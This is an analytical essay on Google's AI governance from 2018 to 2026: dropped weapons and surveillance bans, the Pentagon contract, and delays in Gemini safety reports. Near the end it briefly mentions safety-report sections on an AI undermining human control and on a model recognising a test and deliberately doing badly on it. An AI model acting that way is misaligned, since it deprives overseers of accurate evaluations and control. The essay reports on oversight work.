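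When Marketplace asked how the public could trust products that Google's own employees had objected to, Manyika said that staff were just as divided over the company's speed and that he loved the "incredible amount of debate" inside it. Several employees told Bloomberg that Google had used community guidelines to restrict the mailing lists and channels where they once voiced doubts. Debate protects users only if the people who object can sometimes delay a release, and Gennai herself said that Bard's reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead.

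## Critics on commitments: weapons and safety reports since 2025

Google added several rules against certain kinds of projects to its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Staff who had no power to stop such a project could still point to these rules. Google deleted them in February 2025. Seven weeks later, it released its most capable model without a safety report, and critics accused it of breaking a promise to governments.

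### The 2018 bans and the 2025 rewriting

In 2018 Google named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people
- technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

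Only the ban on overall harm had an exception, which let Google go ahead where it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Under the other bans, Google could not justify a weapon by its revenue or even its usefulness. Those bans came closest in the principles to putting the avoidance of harm above business, as the January 2023 letter described. They did not rule out all military work, and Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

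Manyika and Hassabis announced the replacement on February 4, 2025, in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles are grouped under "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". Google dropped all four bans but kept a more general test from 2018, which was to proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". That test had been listed under "Be socially beneficial", and almost the same sentence now comes first under "Bold Innovation". Google had previously ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance whatever the benefits, but under the new principles it would weigh their benefits against their risks, as with any other application.

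The 2025 text also officially defines "bold", which Google had not done two years earlier. Part of the definition is close to Manyika's "benefit everybody", but it begins with "rapidly innovating and deploying AI in groundbreaking products". In 2023, Manyika had told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up".

In explaining the change, Manyika and Hassabis said that billions of people now use AI, which has become a general-purpose technology. They also said that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies have published frameworks that developers can follow. They argued that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security", among other aims.

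The argument about democracies is a serious case for selling AI to a democratic country's armed forces, but a poor one for dropping the surveillance ban, which covered only surveillance that broke international norms. The common frameworks don't replace the bans either, because they help a developer manage risk by testing a system and documenting the results, whereas the bans listed systems Google would refuse to build. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention in their post that they were removing any bans.

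In 2018 Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products, which is why critics treated the deletion as a broken commitment. But Google also said then that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, and it had never promised to keep the principles forever.

EPIC, an American privacy group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google's language was vague, and urged the company to put preventing harm ahead of profit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) examined the wording more closely. Google once said it would not build technology whose purpose contravened human rights, but now promises oversight and due diligence "to align with" them. The center called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless".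 The new wording is broader in that it applies to every product, not only those built for an abusive purpose. But Google decides how much oversight is "appropriate", and an outsider would find it hard to show that it had fallen short.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* overstates both Google's old restrictions and its new position. Google had not banned all AI whose main purpose is surveillance, and Manyika and Hassabis did not say they wanted to build weapons. The organization's best point is that Google's workers could at least cite the old principles when they objected to a project.

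According to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis said in an interview after the announcement that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out the discrepancy in an internal channel. Hassabis's remark is roughly true of the test that weighs benefits against risks, but not of the principles as a whole.

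### The Pentagon contract

Google's leaders relied on that test when staff asked about military work. At a company meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, said the "north star" was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach. But Turner quotes him as saying that his 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

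In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service powered by Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Both systems were unclassified. On April 27 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google confirmed the next day that it had agreed to provide Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

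Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for the two purposes that worried employees most: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Lawyers doubt that this wording is binding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Google's terms contain no guarantee against mass surveillance and require the company to remove technical safeguards that hinder the government (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Legal experts also told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system.

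The 2018 bans might not have stopped this contract. Google could have argued that the weapons ban did not cover Gemini, because it is a general-purpose model whose main purpose is not to injure anyone. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on a drone, and that the danger is the precedent for more capable systems. The surveillance ban would have been harder to get around. The Next Web notes that Google cannot see what the Pentagon asks Gemini on a classified network, so Google could hardly promise that nobody would use its AI for abusive surveillance.

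Google says it is "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counts eight companies in the agreements that the US government announced on May 1, so the Pentagon would have had other suppliers if Google had refused. Refusing was also risky. When Anthropic rejected the "all lawful purposes" language, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop using its products.

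This explains Google's decision to sign better than it explains the terms. Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though he warned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract. If he is right, Google accepted weaker protection than a competitor had obtained from the same customer. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it on to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner.

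Google did withdraw from one military project in February 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for autonomous drone swarms, after advancing in the competition. The official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. This is the best evidence that Google's reviewers still have some influence over military work, even without a ban to cite.

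The two decisions fit a distinction Manyika and Hassabis drew in their 2025 post between work that needs custom research and work that relies on widely available technology. Google had listed a similar factor in 2018. The distinction keeps Google's engineers from designing weapons, but it doesn't protect someone whom an analyst wrongly identifies as a target with Gemini's help, since that mistake is just as deadly when the model is widely available.

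The protests had much less effect than those of 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition and Google let the Maven contract expire. About 1,000 had signed the new letter by May. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize.

Some staff left instead. A director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and Turner left the same month. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August several employees had said publicly that they had quit over the deal. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, resigned in October. She also objects to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest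 of Pentagon Contract*). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract bars Google from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads".

Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to be unable to veto them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's report. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts by a consistent process and follows its AI Principles. That may well be true, but the principles no longer name any use that Google must refuse.

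### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

The second dispute concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. (A Fortune report dates the summit to February, but the *Fourth progress report* of Britain's AI Security Institute, published shortly before the summit, describes tests from April.) The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforces them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* focuses on two of them. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in the assessment, "if at all".

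PauseAI, an activist group, and press reports give the following sequence for 2025:

- **March 25:** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free, as an "experimental" model, and published nothing about its safety tests.
- **April 3:** Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was experimental.
- **April 9:** Fortune (2025) reported that the omission appeared to break promises made at the White House in 2023 as well as at international summits. Google said it had tested the model internally but did not answer questions about the AI Security Institute.
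- **April 16:** Google published a six-page card, 22 days after the release. It did not mention outside testing.
- **April 28:** Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them.
- **May 9:** Google revised the card again. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available.
- **Late June:** Google published a longer report, still without the testers' names.

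Google had also called Bard an "experiment", and the label was no more convincing for this model, since anyone could use it. PauseAI says the "preview" version, which did get a model card, was essentially the same. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's safety information "meager". Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

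In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, and to name outside testers and say when each had access to the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the AI Security Institute was among those who had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

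The charge is weak for the first commitment and much stronger for the eighth. The first requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and the passage PauseAI quotes sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI says only that Google violated the commitment's "spirit." Under the eighth, Google promised to explain how governments were involved, but for months it would not say whether they were involved at all. The August statement named the institute but did not give the date the institute got access to the model. If it got access after March 25, its tests could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

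Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Still, Google had presented itself as a pioneer of model cards in the January 2023 letter, and its own card came out after the public had been using the model for three weeks.

### The Frontier Safety Framework and later reports

On the day Google dropped its bans, it also strengthened its rules for dangerous models. The Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024, and the second version, of February 2025, added the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. A third followed that September. Google sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes precautions. It then tests its strongest models against them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework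 Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI that speeds up AI research
- harmful manipulation of people

The framework is more specific than anything in the AI Principles because Google has to describe a dangerous ability before it finds one. But it covers only what a model can do, so it does not replace the bans, which covered what Google would let people do with it. For example, a model could stay below every critical level and still help an agency sort through citizens' private data.

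Google did much better with its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing a report at launch in November 2025 that explained how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also named outside testers, including the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. That met part of the lawmakers' request, but the progress report does not state when or for how long each tester had access.

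More detail about outside testing is possible. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight companies in November 2025. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one of Google's competitors, with the subject each examined, and gives the longest period of access as two to three weeks. The comparison is of limited use for judging Google's progress because the institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assessed Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which preceded Gemini 3.

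According to the progress report, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, and other groups review the products built on them. This arrangement is clearer than the one for Bard, whose reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead. But the forum is internal, and Google does not say in the report whether it has ever delayed or refused a launch. In 2025, the company's specialist testers completed more than 350 exercises in which they tried to make its systems misbehave. That shows a lot of effort, but readers would learn more from how many serious faults the testers found and how many Google fixed before release.

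Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president of trust and safety, writes in the foreword that responsibility is "not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people broad access to AI. Pichai made the same argument in New Delhi that month. But Google already counts broad access as a benefit when it weighs benefits against risks, so treating access as part of responsibility as well counts it twice in favor of a release.

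Google's safety reporting kept improving with Gemini 4. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google gave the first version, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these partners got it without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks so that they could find and repair software flaws, while other customers had to wait. Google had taken the same approach with Universal Translator and was now applying it to one of its main products. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on the model's safety, followed on October 13.

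Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. About a third of it deals with loss of control, a danger Manyika and his cosignatories left out of their list of risks in January 2023. Google also considers whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it.

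The timing of reports matters more now than it did in 2025, because Google replaces its models faster. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model than Argon, on October 28, four weeks after Argon's first release (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Developers, businesses and consumers could use it from November 10 (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro took three months. With a delay like that today, Google would release its next model before outsiders could read the full report on the previous one.
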